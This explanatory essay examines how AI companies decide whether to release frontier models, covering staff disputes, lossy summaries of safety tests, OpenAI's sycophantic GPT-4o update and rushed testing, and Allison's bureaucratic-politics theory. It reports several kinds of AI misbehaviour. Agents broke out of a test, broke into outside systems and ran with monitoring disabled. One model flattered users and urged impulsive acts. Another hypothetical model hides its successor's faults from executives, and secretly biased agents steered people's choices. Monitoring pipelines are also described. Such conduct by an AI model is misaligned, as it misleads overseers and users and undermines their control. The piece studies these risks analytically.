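### The November report

On 24 November Axios reported, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their strongest models. Sources described tests in which systems had become difficult or at times impossible to control, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. Daily Sabah reported that some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only or offer limited access through business, scientific and mathematical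 applications.

So there were at least four positions, more than a contest between safety and product would suggest. The internal-only option could divide people who had been on the same side. It would satisfy someone who mainly worried that criminals would misuse the model, but would do much less for someone who feared that the model itself would deceive its overseers or break out, as OpenAI's agents had done from an internal test. Anthropic made a similar point in its reply, saying that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger “Model 2”* (2026) reported that the company had described such a model in August, an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and data generation.

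The report is strong evidence that these arguments were taking place, but weak evidence of how many people were on each side. Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story but few compared with the roughly 16,000 people LinkedIn listed at the two companies in July. Reporters also tend to hear from unhappy people.

### Job or belief

A well-known saying in the study of government is that "where you stand depends on where you sit." If this is true of AI companies, a person's job should predict which side they take. Mint described the November dispute in roughly these terms, as one between worried workers and a management intent on keeping its place in the race.

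The petition does not fit that picture well. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, signed and wrote that a rapid acceleration in capabilities might be dangerous. A pretraining employee at OpenAI wrote that he was afraid of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Product managers at Google and Meta signed, as did a recruiter and a public-sector account executive at Anthropic. Rank does not divide people neatly either. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote of AI developers that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

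But the list cannot show that people's jobs make no difference to whether they sign. Many signers gave no title, and many others gave only "Member of Technical Staff", a title Joseph shares with Joe Carlsmith, who wrote an essay on restraining AI development for the sake of safety. Working out whether safety researchers or salespeople signed at a higher rate would also require knowing how many of each the companies employ.

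Beliefs also affect which jobs people take. Someone who is very worried about AI may choose safety work, pick Anthropic over Google, or refuse to join any of these companies. Those who feel ignored may leave, and a fast-growing company will replace them with people who have thought less about the risks. Safety staff would then be more worried than product staff even if nobody's job had ever changed their mind. This may partly explain why Anthropic's staff signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's, although having a chief executive who signed probably also made it easier.

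The most plausible reading is that people's beliefs determine whether they are worried, and their jobs affect what they will do about it. Signing a letter to the government required little sacrifice from most people. Asking one's own company to miss a launch while its rivals carry on requires much more, especially from those responsible for revenue, investors or a training run. Altman and Amodei both said in September that they wanted a slower pace, though Altman's offer depended on his rivals. Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. To test this reading properly, researchers would need to know who argued for what before a particular launch, along with each person's role and stated reasons, but the companies keep those records private.

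## How findings change on the way to executives

Executives who decide on a launch have little time for raw test results, so they read summaries, and often summaries of summaries. What they know about a model therefore depends on many small choices by people below them. A faction can turn those choices to its advantage, but even honest people with no agenda can produce a misleading report, because doubts are easier to leave out than results when shortening a document.

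### Uncertainty absorption

In *Organizations* (1958), a founding work of organisation theory, James March and Herbert Simon describe "uncertainty absorption", the loss of doubt and detail when people pass on conclusions drawn from evidence instead of the evidence itself. Suppose a tester spends a week watching a model give laboratory advice, some of it expert and some of it nonsense. She writes that the model "performs below expert level", and everyone above her then works from that sentence. Because they can't check it against what she saw, they can only judge it by how careful she is and which way she usually leans.

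March and Simon saw this as normal, since an organisation could hardly function if every manager re-examined all the evidence. They argued that whoever turns evidence into a conclusion gains influence over the decision, even without formal authority, because colleagues then treat the conclusion as a fact. At OpenAI, whoever drafts the Capabilities Report would therefore have considerable influence.

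Experts often leave out their doubts for innocent reasons, though some advisers are vague on purpose. According to *Communicating Uncertainty* in Issues in Science and Technology, some experts feel that stating their uncertainty explicitly would convey more precision than they have. A biologist might refuse to write "70% confident" because the number seems made up. Even weather forecasters, who routinely give a percentage chance of rain, sometimes go back to sharing less than they know. Decision-makers who aren't told how strong the evidence is have to guess, and they may trust a weak finding or dismiss a strong one.

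### One result, three summaries

This example is invented. A company wants to know whether its new model can help an amateur work out why a laboratory experiment failed. The model solves 34 of 60 test problems, and the company has set an indicative threshold of 40. The tester's write-up includes three caveats:

- Sixty problems is a small sample. Allowing for chance, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 68%, and the threshold is equivalent to 67%.
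- The model refused to answer nine problems, which the tester counted as failures. It solved two-thirds of the 51 it attempted. At the same rate it would have solved six of the nine, for a total of 40, exactly the threshold.
- The tester used a version two weeks older than the one the company plans to release.

She concludes that the model may have reached the threshold and suggests repeating the test with a version that does not refuse. Her result then passes through three summaries.

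| Document | Text | Missing by this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Tester's write-up, four pages | "34 of 60 against a threshold of 40. We cannot rule out that the model has reached it. We suggest a retest." | Nothing |
| Team lead's summary, one paragraph | "The model scored 34 of 60, below the indicative threshold of 40. Nine refusals may have lowered the score slightly." | The margin of error, the older version and the suggested retest |
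| Committee report, one line among twelve tests | "Laboratory troubleshooting: below threshold, with minor caveats." | The score, and how close it was |
| Slide for executives | "Below" | Any sign of doubt |

The finding changed on its way to the slide, though nobody lied. The team lead wrote "slightly" because nine refusals sounded like a small number and she had not done the arithmetic. She left out the suggested retest because she was summarising results. The committee's drafter then reasonably paraphrased "slightly" as "minor". An executive reading the slide cannot tell this model from one that solved three problems out of 60.

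Real companies have used ratings almost as short as this. Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated each risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) explains that the company could deploy only a model that scored Medium or below after safeguards. When a company ties a rating to a consequence in advance, executives cannot talk their way past an unwelcome result as easily as they could with four pages of caveats. But the launch decision can then depend on the choice between "Medium" and "High", which gives people who want a launch good reason to focus on that choice.

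### Selection and baselines

The selection of findings starts before anyone writes a summary. The AI research blog Interconnects estimated that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before one update to its GPT-4o model in 2025. An executive cannot consider hundreds of signals, so someone has to choose which ones to report. Picking the tests with clear results is natural, but it can leave out the tests that nobody knows how to interpret, where a new kind of problem may well show up first.

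Readers are even less likely to notice a test that nobody ran. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini mentioned that an older model, GPT-4o, could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning (extra training on specialised data). It gave no such result for any newer model, as The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* pointed out. Someone reading the report quickly could have missed that the result was not about o3-mini.

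Writers also choose what to compare a result with. If 2% of amateurs complete a dangerous procedure without a model's help and 4% complete it with help, a writer can report that the model doubled the success rate, that it raised the rate by two percentage points, or that 96% of amateurs who had its help still failed. All three statements are accurate, but they would probably give an executive quite different impressions.

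The choice of baseline can matter even more over several releases. OpenAI's High threshold in biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021. A launch team may prefer to compare it with the model that customers already use, which is a reasonable way to see what one release would change. But if each of five successive models is 10% more dangerous than the last, the increase can look small in every report while the total rises by 61%. In arguments about "marginal risk", the baseline is rivals' models, which are usually getting more dangerous too.

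### When numbers outweigh judgement

OpenAI has published the best account of a company relying on numbers over judgement and regretting it. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described how the update had passed review.

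Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions about things like mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good, as did those of the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI compared their reactions with those of other users. OpenAI also used what it informally calls "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. Some of these testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

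The testers did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's launch process had no evaluation for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Decision-makers therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against the testers' vague unease. They launched the update because users seemed to like it, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

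OpenAI's decision to launch despite its testers' unease is understandable. A tester who feels that something is off can't measure the problem or prove that it is worse than last time. Strange models are common in AI development, and Interconnects observed that people trying to work out what is wrong with one may start to doubt themselves. OpenAI did not report how many earlier updates had felt slightly off to someone and turned out fine. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether the testers' unease should have been enough to stop a launch.

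The favourable numbers were weaker evidence than they looked, because OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal and its A/B tests also counted such ratings. The company acknowledges that users sometimes prefer more agreeable answers. Training on their ratings could therefore make the model more agreeable, and the A/B tests would record this as an improvement. The expert testers gave the only warning that did not depend on what users liked.

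OpenAI also thinks several changes may have combined to cause the problem, including changes to how the model used memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. A summary listing several successful improvements would have been accurate but would not have shown their combined effect.

OpenAI's staff knew by Sunday 27 April that the model was misbehaving. They changed its system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Until then, the company had used its evaluations of hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It then promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try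 some models early.

These changes are useful, but their effect depends largely on how OpenAI applies them. The company did not say how strong a tester's misgivings must be to stop a launch, who has to pass them on, who approved the April update, or what those people read. Even afterwards, staff emphasised different causes in statements collected in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, pointed to the unintended effects of the model's initial instructions, while Joanne Jang, the head of model behaviour, said the company had not used feedback with enough nuance.

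### Late findings and the GPT-4o launch

A finding can reach executives with all its caveats and still arrive too late. If testers find a problem while a model is in training, engineers can change the training. A week before launch, the same finding probably means a delay or a restriction, and after launch it may mean withdrawing a product that people are using.

The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. In a July 2024 Washington Post report, three people familiar with the matter said some members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. Staff squeezed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints, and OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. Many employees had expected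 the model to pass but were dismayed that the company treated its new procedure as an afterthought.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and would allow more time in future. A representative of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, said a week was enough to complete the tests but conceded the timing had been "squeezed" and was not the best way to do it.

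The representative also described how the company had prepared. In April he had warned its leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that time would be tight. They agreed to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the evaluations showed anything alarming. The team held rehearsals and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the SAG, which received a scorecard of the risks, to expect little time to analyse the results.

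The fallback plan was better than the complaints about a rushed process might suggest, because a bad result could have changed what OpenAI released without moving the date. But it would have worked only if the result was obviously bad within the week. An ambiguous result like the invented 34 out of 60 would have needed more testing, which there was no time for. Haste also makes uncertainty absorption worse, because a committee with little time has to rely more on the scorecard and less on the evidence behind it.

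Some outside testing continued after the launch. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* says that more than 100 external red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, worked on various versions from early March to late June 2024. The testing done after the launch may have helped with the features OpenAI had held back, but it could not have informed the decision to launch in May. OpenAI published the system card on 8 August, almost three months after the launch.

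### Testing time since 2024

Less than a year after Held's promise, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to evaluate o3, a new reasoning model, compared with six months for GPT-4. People involved said the tests were less thorough and had too few resources. One current tester called the approach "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Several outlets repeated the story, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), but they all relied on the Financial Times's sources, so their reports do not independently confirm it.

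A former technical employee also complained that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", versions of models still in development. OpenAI answered that these were nearly identical to the final models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also argued that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

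With good automation, OpenAI can probably run more tests in a few days than it could in weeks without it, so the fall from six months to days overstates how much testing was lost. But automation speeds up only some of the work. Laboratory studies with human participants still take about as long as before, and so do arguments between experts about whether an odd result matters. A company that keeps shortening its schedule will come to depend on the tests that finish in time.

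Neither OpenAI nor its rivals seem to have published a comparable figure for 2026. OpenAI's slower release of Astra and its delay of GPT-6.1 Astra show that it will now slow or delay a release for safety reasons, but not how long testers had with either model. The time between the last result and the decision is a better guide than the length of testing to whether a finding could have changed the decision, but companies do not normally disclose it.

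### What OpenAI's directors heard

Directors are at the end of the reporting chain, and the clearest example is a dispute over what Altman told OpenAI's board about safety approvals for GPT-4. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an account by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, in which Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that the committee had approved only one.

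The New Yorker published a similar account in April 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, the magazine reported that Toner had asked for the documentation and found that the most controversial features lacked approval. Both accounts rely on insiders, quite possibly the same ones, so they may not be independent.

Sworn evidence came out in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI went to trial. The reported evidence is more about Altman's general relationship with the board than about the three enhancements. According to the Daily Journal, Toner testified that she was used to the board not being informed and that it had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. The local news site Piedmont Exedra quoted another former director, Natasha McCauley: "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO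 was telling us." In the court record reproduced in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever confirmed that he had sent a 52-page memo to the independent directors.

According to Futurism, Murati also testified that Altman had once wrongly told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board. Possibly referring to the same episode, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. But the lawyer was asking an expert witness to assume this when answering a question, and the expert had no role in deciding whether it was true.

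Altman rejects the broader accusation of dishonesty. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he testified, according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that he called his removal in November 2023 an "incredible betrayal" and said the directors had offered little justification beyond the claim that he had not been forthcoming with them. Neither response settles what he told the board about the three enhancements.

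OpenAI has also pointed to a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which examined 30,000 documents and found a "breakdown in trust" between the board and Altman, according to Fortune (2024). The review concluded that concerns about product safety or security were not the reason for the board's decision. In *OpenAI #12*, thezvi, who is much more critical of Altman, also rejects AI safety as the reason. Neither conclusion settles whether the directors had received accurate information about an approval, because a board that removes a chief executive it no longer believes may also doubt what he said about safety approvals.

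The verdict does not settle the matter either, because Musk's claims were about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims. The witnesses also had their own interests. McCauley and Sutskever had voted to remove Altman, and Murati now runs a competing AI company.

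The discrepancy could also have been an honest mistake. A committee might approve one feature, raise no strong objection to the other two and plan to return to them later, and a busy executive might report this to the board as three approvals. No public document shows that this happened. But a director who heard only the summary could not have told an honest simplification from a lie. According to The New Yorker, Toner found the discrepancy only because she asked for the documents, which a director has little reason to do when the summary is reassuring.

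### Assessments that AI models help to write

AI models now do some of the summarising. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research reviewed what the companies have disclosed about this. Apollo tests models for signs of deception and has probed the monitoring systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers found that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, generate test data and test environments for evaluations, and also summarise, filter and analyse the findings. In the invented example, a model may now be doing the team lead's job.

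The clearest numbers come from Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for possible harm. After automated filtering and AI summarisation, people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Anthropic has acknowledged that it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps". Recursive summarisation, or summarising summaries, is how the invented tester's caveats disappeared. Anthropic also conceded in February 2026 that its teams might rely on a model's help with tasks that affect the integrity of evaluations.

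This is not necessarily worse than what it replaces. Nobody could read 100,000 transcripts a week, but a model can, without fatigue or pressure from a launch date. A company could also have a second model compare each summary with the original and list the missing caveats. But a model that summarises badly may repeat the same mistake thousands of times, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that monitors may share the blind spots of the agents they watch.

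People also seem quite easy to steer when a model prepares their options. In a trial by Anthropic researchers, which Pistillo and colleagues cite, each participant worked with an AI agent that the researchers had secretly told to favour one option. Participants chose that option 86% of the time. Measuring the agents' effect would also require knowing how often people chose the same options unaided. Because the researchers introduced the bias themselves, the trial gives no reason to think that the assistants companies actually use are biased.

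People still make the go/no-go decisions. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge this in the body of their report, where they call decision-making the least advanced part of the handover to AI. But their opening summary lists safety assessments and deployment decisions among the functions that companies are already delegating. An executive who read only the summary would think the handover had gone further than the evidence shows.

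They worry most about a hypothetical case in which a model with aims its developers did not intend helps evaluate its own successor, hides the successor's faults, and so leads executives to approve something unsafe. They argue that this could happen before AI research is fully automated, which they say the companies expect in 2027 or 2028. The misbehaviour they report so far includes agents breaking into outside systems and running with monitoring disabled, but they give no example of an agent distorting a report to executives. They suggest that companies plant flawed proposals among those that agents submit for approval and count how many the human decision-makers reject. As of November 2026, no company had published a comparable test of the people who review what its monitors flag.

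## The bureaucratic-politics theory and its critics

Bureaucratic politics is the theory that an organisation's decisions result from bargaining among officials with different interests and unequal power. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, gave the theory its best-known form in a 1969 article and in the book *Essence of Decision* (1971). He was writing about governments on the edge of nuclear war. Researchers in many other fields have since borrowed his ideas, though critics have disputed almost every part of them.

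Allison argued that people who explain government decisions usually rely on a model they have never spelled out. He described three such models and used each to explain the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy assembled a group of advisers, known as the ExCom, who spent a week comparing six responses, including an invasion and doing nothing. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade. The three models lead to different explanations of why he chose a blockade rather than an air strike.

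### Three explanations of the blockade

| | Rational actor | Organisational routine | Governmental politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | A choice by the government, treated as one person | The output of organisations following their usual procedures | The result of bargaining among officials |
| Assumptions | The government has one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of what each would lead to | Separate organisations hold the information and the equipment, and leaders can choose only among things these organisations already know how to do | Several officials share power and want partly different things |
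| Kind of explanation | Find the goal that the action served best | Find the routine that produced the action or limited the choice | Find out who took part, what each wanted and how some of them prevailed |

A rational-actor explanation compares the options by how well they served American aims. Doing nothing would have let the Soviet Union ignore a solemn public warning from the president, and diplomacy would have given it time to finish the missile sites. An air strike would have killed Russians and might have led to an attack on Berlin or Turkey. A blockade was firm but left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and any clash would have been in the Caribbean, where the US Navy was much stronger. The explanation is complete once the blockade looks sensible, which is also its weakness, because an inventive analyst can usually find some goal that makes an action look sensible.

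An explanation based on organisational routine starts with the options the Air Force could offer. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first preferred a "surgical" air strike that would hit only the missiles. Air Force planners worked from an existing plan for a much larger attack, which also covered airports and storage depots and needed at least 500 sorties. Their manuals classed the missiles as "mobile", so they had to allow for some being moved before the bombers arrived. The commander would not promise more than 90% success, and Kennedy chose the blockade. The following week, a closer look showed that moving the missiles would take about six days, and a small strike became an option again.

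Under the governmental-politics model, the analyst asks what each participant wanted. Kennedy had publicly attacked critics of his Cuba policy, congressional elections were approaching, and he said he feared impeachment if he failed to act. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, initially favoured diplomacy. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, compared a surprise air strike to Pearl Harbor. These two and the president's aide Theodore Sorensen came to support the blockade, while the military chiefs wanted to use force. In Allison's account, Kennedy cared about who supported each option as well as what they said, and the people he trusted most supported the blockade.

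These explanations can all be partly true. The Air Force's estimate may have weakened the case for a strike and helped the blockade's supporters persuade a president who also had good strategic reasons to agree with them. This makes it hard to say how much of the decision any one model explains.

### Five claims in the governmental-politics model

The third model combines several claims, and an organisation might fit some of them but not others.

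1. People's positions follow from their jobs. This is the claim in the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit". Allison thought a person's job was enough for a reliable prediction of their position, although he also wrote that people bring "baggage" to a job, such as commitments to particular projects and debts to groups in society.
2. Power and skill decide outcomes. Power includes formal authority, expertise and control of information. An official also has to be willing to use it and good at doing so, which means that two people with the same job may not have the same influence.
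3. The result may be something nobody chose. Allison called a decision a "resultant", a term from physics for the combined effect of forces pulling in different directions. If one official wants ten new ships and another wants none, they may settle on five, which both think is the wrong number.
4. Action channels shape who counts. An action channel is an established procedure for making or carrying out a certain kind of decision, and it determines who takes part and at what stage. A person with a strong argument and no place in the channel may have no effect.
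5. The decision and its execution differ. The people who carry out an order have their own habits and interests, and the leader can check only some of what they do.

Allison's example of the fifth claim was the position of the blockade. Kennedy ordered the Navy to intercept ships closer to Cuba, to give Khrushchev more time to think, and published accounts reported that the Navy obeyed despite its protests. Allison inferred from where sailors boarded one ship, and how long a destroyer had been trailing it, that the Navy had probably stayed on its original line. The inference is clever, but it is weaker evidence than the Navy's orders and logs would be.

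Morton Halperin, who worked on defence policy in the Johnson and Nixon administrations and wrote with Allison in 1972, paid more attention to how officials influence the information a president sees. In *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974), he described how they report the facts that support their case and leave out others, request studies from people likely to reach the conclusion they want, and keep anyone with awkward facts away from the president. Allison described a similar trick, in which an organisation presents one real option alongside two extremes that nobody would pick.

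Halperin's officials deliberately leave information out of their reports, while the honest summarisers in March and Simon's account of uncertainty absorption do so by accident. The report that reaches the leader may look the same in both cases. An investigator would need many reports by the same people to tell the two apart, by checking whether the omissions usually favoured their own side.

### How much the chief executive controls

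The most direct attack on the theory, Krasner's *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), came a year after Allison's book. Krasner argued that the theory made the president look like one bargainer among many, when he picks most of the other bargainers and sets the rules. He appoints people who share his values and can dismiss them if they stop doing so. He also controls access to himself, the most important action channel. Robert Kennedy was in the ExCom because his brother wanted him there, though his job gave him no claim to a place. When Cuban-based forces shot down a U-2 on 27 October, the ExCom decided to bomb an anti-aircraft missile site in response, but the president overruled it.

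Krasner also found that people's jobs were a poor guide to their views. The military chiefs urged the use of force, but McNamara, who was in charge of the military, was much less warlike. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state whom Kennedy brought in for the crisis, had no department to defend. In the debates over Vietnam in 1966 and 1967, the defense secretary argued for diplomacy and the secretary of state took the military's side. Supporters of the theory can reply that Allison allowed for the baggage people bring to their jobs. But if baggage can explain every exception, no set of views could count against the claim that people's jobs shape their views.

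Some of Allison's evidence for organisational rivalry was also weaker than it looked. He emphasised a ten-day gap between the decision to fly a U-2 over western Cuba and the successful flight, during which the CIA and the Air Force argued over who would fly the plane. Krasner attributes only five of the ten days to the argument and the rest to an engine failure and bad weather. He also doubts that a more optimistic Air Force estimate would have led Kennedy to choose a strike over the blockade. Kennedy had learned to distrust military estimates after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, and he could still order a strike later if the blockade failed.

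Krasner also objected to the theory on moral grounds. Voters can hold a president responsible only if he controls what the government does. Blaming bad policy on the bureaucracy gives leaders an excuse, and Krasner thought the theory had already given them one for Vietnam.

Krasner did concede that officials may get their way when the president isn't paying attention, that some options never reach him, and that in a crisis he may not have time to improve the options he is given. Krasner found Allison most convincing on how decisions are carried out, since Kennedy had great difficulty controlling the blockade even though he gave it nearly all his time. For instance, the Navy was forcing Soviet submarines to surface before Kennedy knew it had made contact with Soviet vessels.

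According to Bendor and Hammond's *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992), Robert Art (1973) objected that senior officials often share a view of the world, which leaves them little to bargain over. Art found that American leaders agreed unanimously on the need for force in Korea and the Dominican Republic, and that only one or two principal advisers questioned that need in Cuba and Vietnam. When advisers do split, the president may gain power because he can choose the side he already prefers.

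Art expected officials to do better on what he called "bread and butter issues", such as a department's budget, when neither the president nor the relevant members of Congress cared much about the result. Wilfrid Kohl (1975) tested six models of foreign policy-making and found some support for this view. According to Bendor and Hammond, he found that bureaucratic politics flourished mainly when the president and his closest aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear view on it.

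Bendor and Hammond suggest two reasons why a president who can dismiss his subordinates might still bargain with them. Subordinates may have allies in Congress who can make trouble for a president who overrules them. Subordinates may also know more than he does about what has gone wrong, what would fix it or whether anyone has carried out his orders. He can reduce this advantage by studying the problem closely and getting information from a wide range of people.

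But an advantage in information would rarely lead to open bargaining. A president who doesn't realise how little he knows would become suspicious if his staff began to negotiate with him, so they would do better to influence him quietly, and Halperin's tactics suit this well. Staff might therefore largely steer a leader's decisions with hardly any visible bargaining. This is a good reply to Krasner, although it defends the theory by giving up its central image of officials haggling.

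### Problems with the models' logic

Bendor and Hammond admired *Essence of Decision*, but their main complaint was that Allison's models were too vague to test. They sorted models of policy-making by four questions: whether there is one decision-maker or several, whether several decision-makers have the same goals, whether decision-makers are perfectly rational, and whether they have complete information. The answers give 12 possible types. The rational-actor model clearly belongs to the simplest, but Allison describes the organisational and governmental-politics models so loosely that both could fit the same type, and evidence for one could then be evidence for the other.

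Bendor and Hammond also thought Allison had given the rational-actor model an unfair test. His version mostly ignores uncertainty and how an opponent will respond, though any sensible government would consider both. They illustrate what is missing with a small game. The United States chooses between close and casual inspection of Cuba, and the Soviet Union chooses whether to install missiles there. If the Americans inspect closely, the Soviets prefer not to install missiles. Close inspection then wastes effort, but if the Americans switch to casual inspection, the Soviets want to install them.

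No pair of fixed choices is stable, so each side has to be unpredictable. In the game, the Americans score 1 for inspecting closely when there are missiles, 2 for inspecting casually when there are none, and −1 for either mistake. If the Soviets install missiles with probability *p*, close inspection gives the Americans an average score of *p* − (1 − *p*), and casual inspection gives them −*p* + 2(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 0.6. At any other value, the Americans would always choose the same kind of inspection, and the Soviets could take advantage of that.

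Inconsistent decisions alone are poor evidence of bureaucratic politics. In the game, the Soviets can install missiles on one occasion and hold back on another in identical circumstances, even though neither government has any internal disagreement. An outsider might mistake this inconsistency for a sign of a quarrel in the Kremlin.

Simple rules can produce erratic behaviour, although Allison expected them to make organisations predictable. Bendor and Hammond give the example of a rule that calculates each year's number from the previous year's, *x*, using 3.7*x*(1 − *x*). Starting from 0.4, it produces 0.888, 0.368 and 0.861, and never settles down. They add that routines often make an organisation more capable than its members. The US Navy had several teams work separately on a key part of its Polaris missile. If three independent teams each have a 50% chance of success, the chance that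 at least one succeeds is 87.5%.

Bendor and Hammond argue that the governmental-politics model has the opposite fault from the rational-actor model, because it includes so many influences, even personality, that it can hardly fail to fit the evidence. It also blurs the difference between goals and beliefs. Two advisers who both want to avoid a war may argue fiercely about whether a blockade or a strike is more likely to start one. They have no reason to bargain until they have tried to persuade each other, and new evidence could end the argument. Bendor and Hammond saw little sign that members of the ExCom traded favours or leaked to the press, as people usually do when they bargain. The president and his closest advisers had also come to prefer the blockade, so it wasn't an outcome that nobody wanted.

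The model describes officials in a hierarchy but contains surprisingly little about what the hierarchy does. Warner Schilling had argued in 1962 that reorganising the American armed forces would change which disputes reached the top. If a single command ran all the forces for an all-out nuclear war, the Air Force and the Navy would settle their quarrel over land-based and sea-based weapons within that command. Other quarrels, such as the one within the Air Force over tactical and strategic aircraft, would move up to the leaders. A reorganisation can therefore change a decision even if nobody changes their opinion.

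Allison and Philip Zelikow published a revised edition in 1999. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein recognised the book's influence but concluded that the new edition did not explain the crisis and left some of the original conceptual problems unresolved.

### Testing the theory on the US Navy

The missile crisis may have been a poor test of the theory, because Kennedy gave it almost all his attention, and officials should have the least influence when a president is that closely involved. Rhodes (1994), in *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?*, chose a case that should have suited the theory much better, the mix of ships and aircraft in the US Navy.

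American naval officers belong to informal "unions" of aviators, submariners and surface sailors, each with its own equipment to protect. The chief of naval operations, the Navy's most senior officer, comes from one of these unions and has great influence over what the Navy buys. Presidents have often left those purchases alone. Rhodes found no evidence in Lyndon Johnson's presidential library that Johnson had ever considered the overall shape of the fleet. Participants and scholars widely believed that rivalry between the unions affected what the Navy bought. If it did, the Navy should have bought more aircraft when an aviator was in charge.

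Rhodes tested this with regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while allowing for others. His model of the budget had roughly this form:

Aircraft share of the budget = *a* + *b* × (aviator in charge) + *c* × (submariner in charge) + *d* × (country at war) + *e* × (year)

Each item in brackets except the year is 1 if true and 0 if not. The theory predicts that *b* is positive, meaning that aircraft get a larger share under an aviator than under a surface sailor. Rhodes applied the model to the budgets for fiscal years 1956 to 1988. He used similar methods on the tonnage of new ships from 1953 to 1988 and on yearly changes in the composition of the fleet from 1950 to 1986, excluding ballistic missile submarines because officials above the Navy made the decisions about those.

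The chief's union made no statistically significant difference to the aircraft budget. The only significant result in that model was a long decline in the share spent on aircraft, whoever was in charge. Elmo Zumwalt, a surface sailor who became chief in 1970, claimed to have corrected his predecessors' bias towards aviation. But aircraft received an average of 34.5% of the procurement budget under him and 35.5% under the three aviators before him, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Under his immediate predecessor, aircraft received only 31.6%.

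In one odd result for new ships, the Navy built fewer surface warships when a submariner was chief but did not build significantly more submarines. This is hard to interpret because no submariner held the post from 1947 until 1982, just after Admiral Hyman Rickover, the Navy's most powerful advocate of nuclear submarines, retired. Overall, Rhodes concluded that knowing officials' interests and power did not help to predict the makeup of the fleet. He had more success with a model based on ideas, particularly the image of naval warfare that the Navy took from the historian Alfred Thayer Mahan.

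This is the best quantitative evidence against the theory described here, but it has limits. Rhodes studied 33 budgets but only about ten chiefs, too few to detect a small effect. Navy secretaries also seem to have sometimes chosen moderates, and the destroyer officer who became chief in 1947 reportedly made a deal with the aviators to get the job. If a chief has promised something to each union, bureaucratic politics may itself produce a balanced fleet.

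The study also measured what the Navy bought rather than what its chiefs argued for, so a chief who was an aviator might have pressed for more aircraft every year and lost. The results therefore count against the combined claim that an official's job determines what he wants and that the most powerful official gets what he wants, but they do not show which half is wrong.

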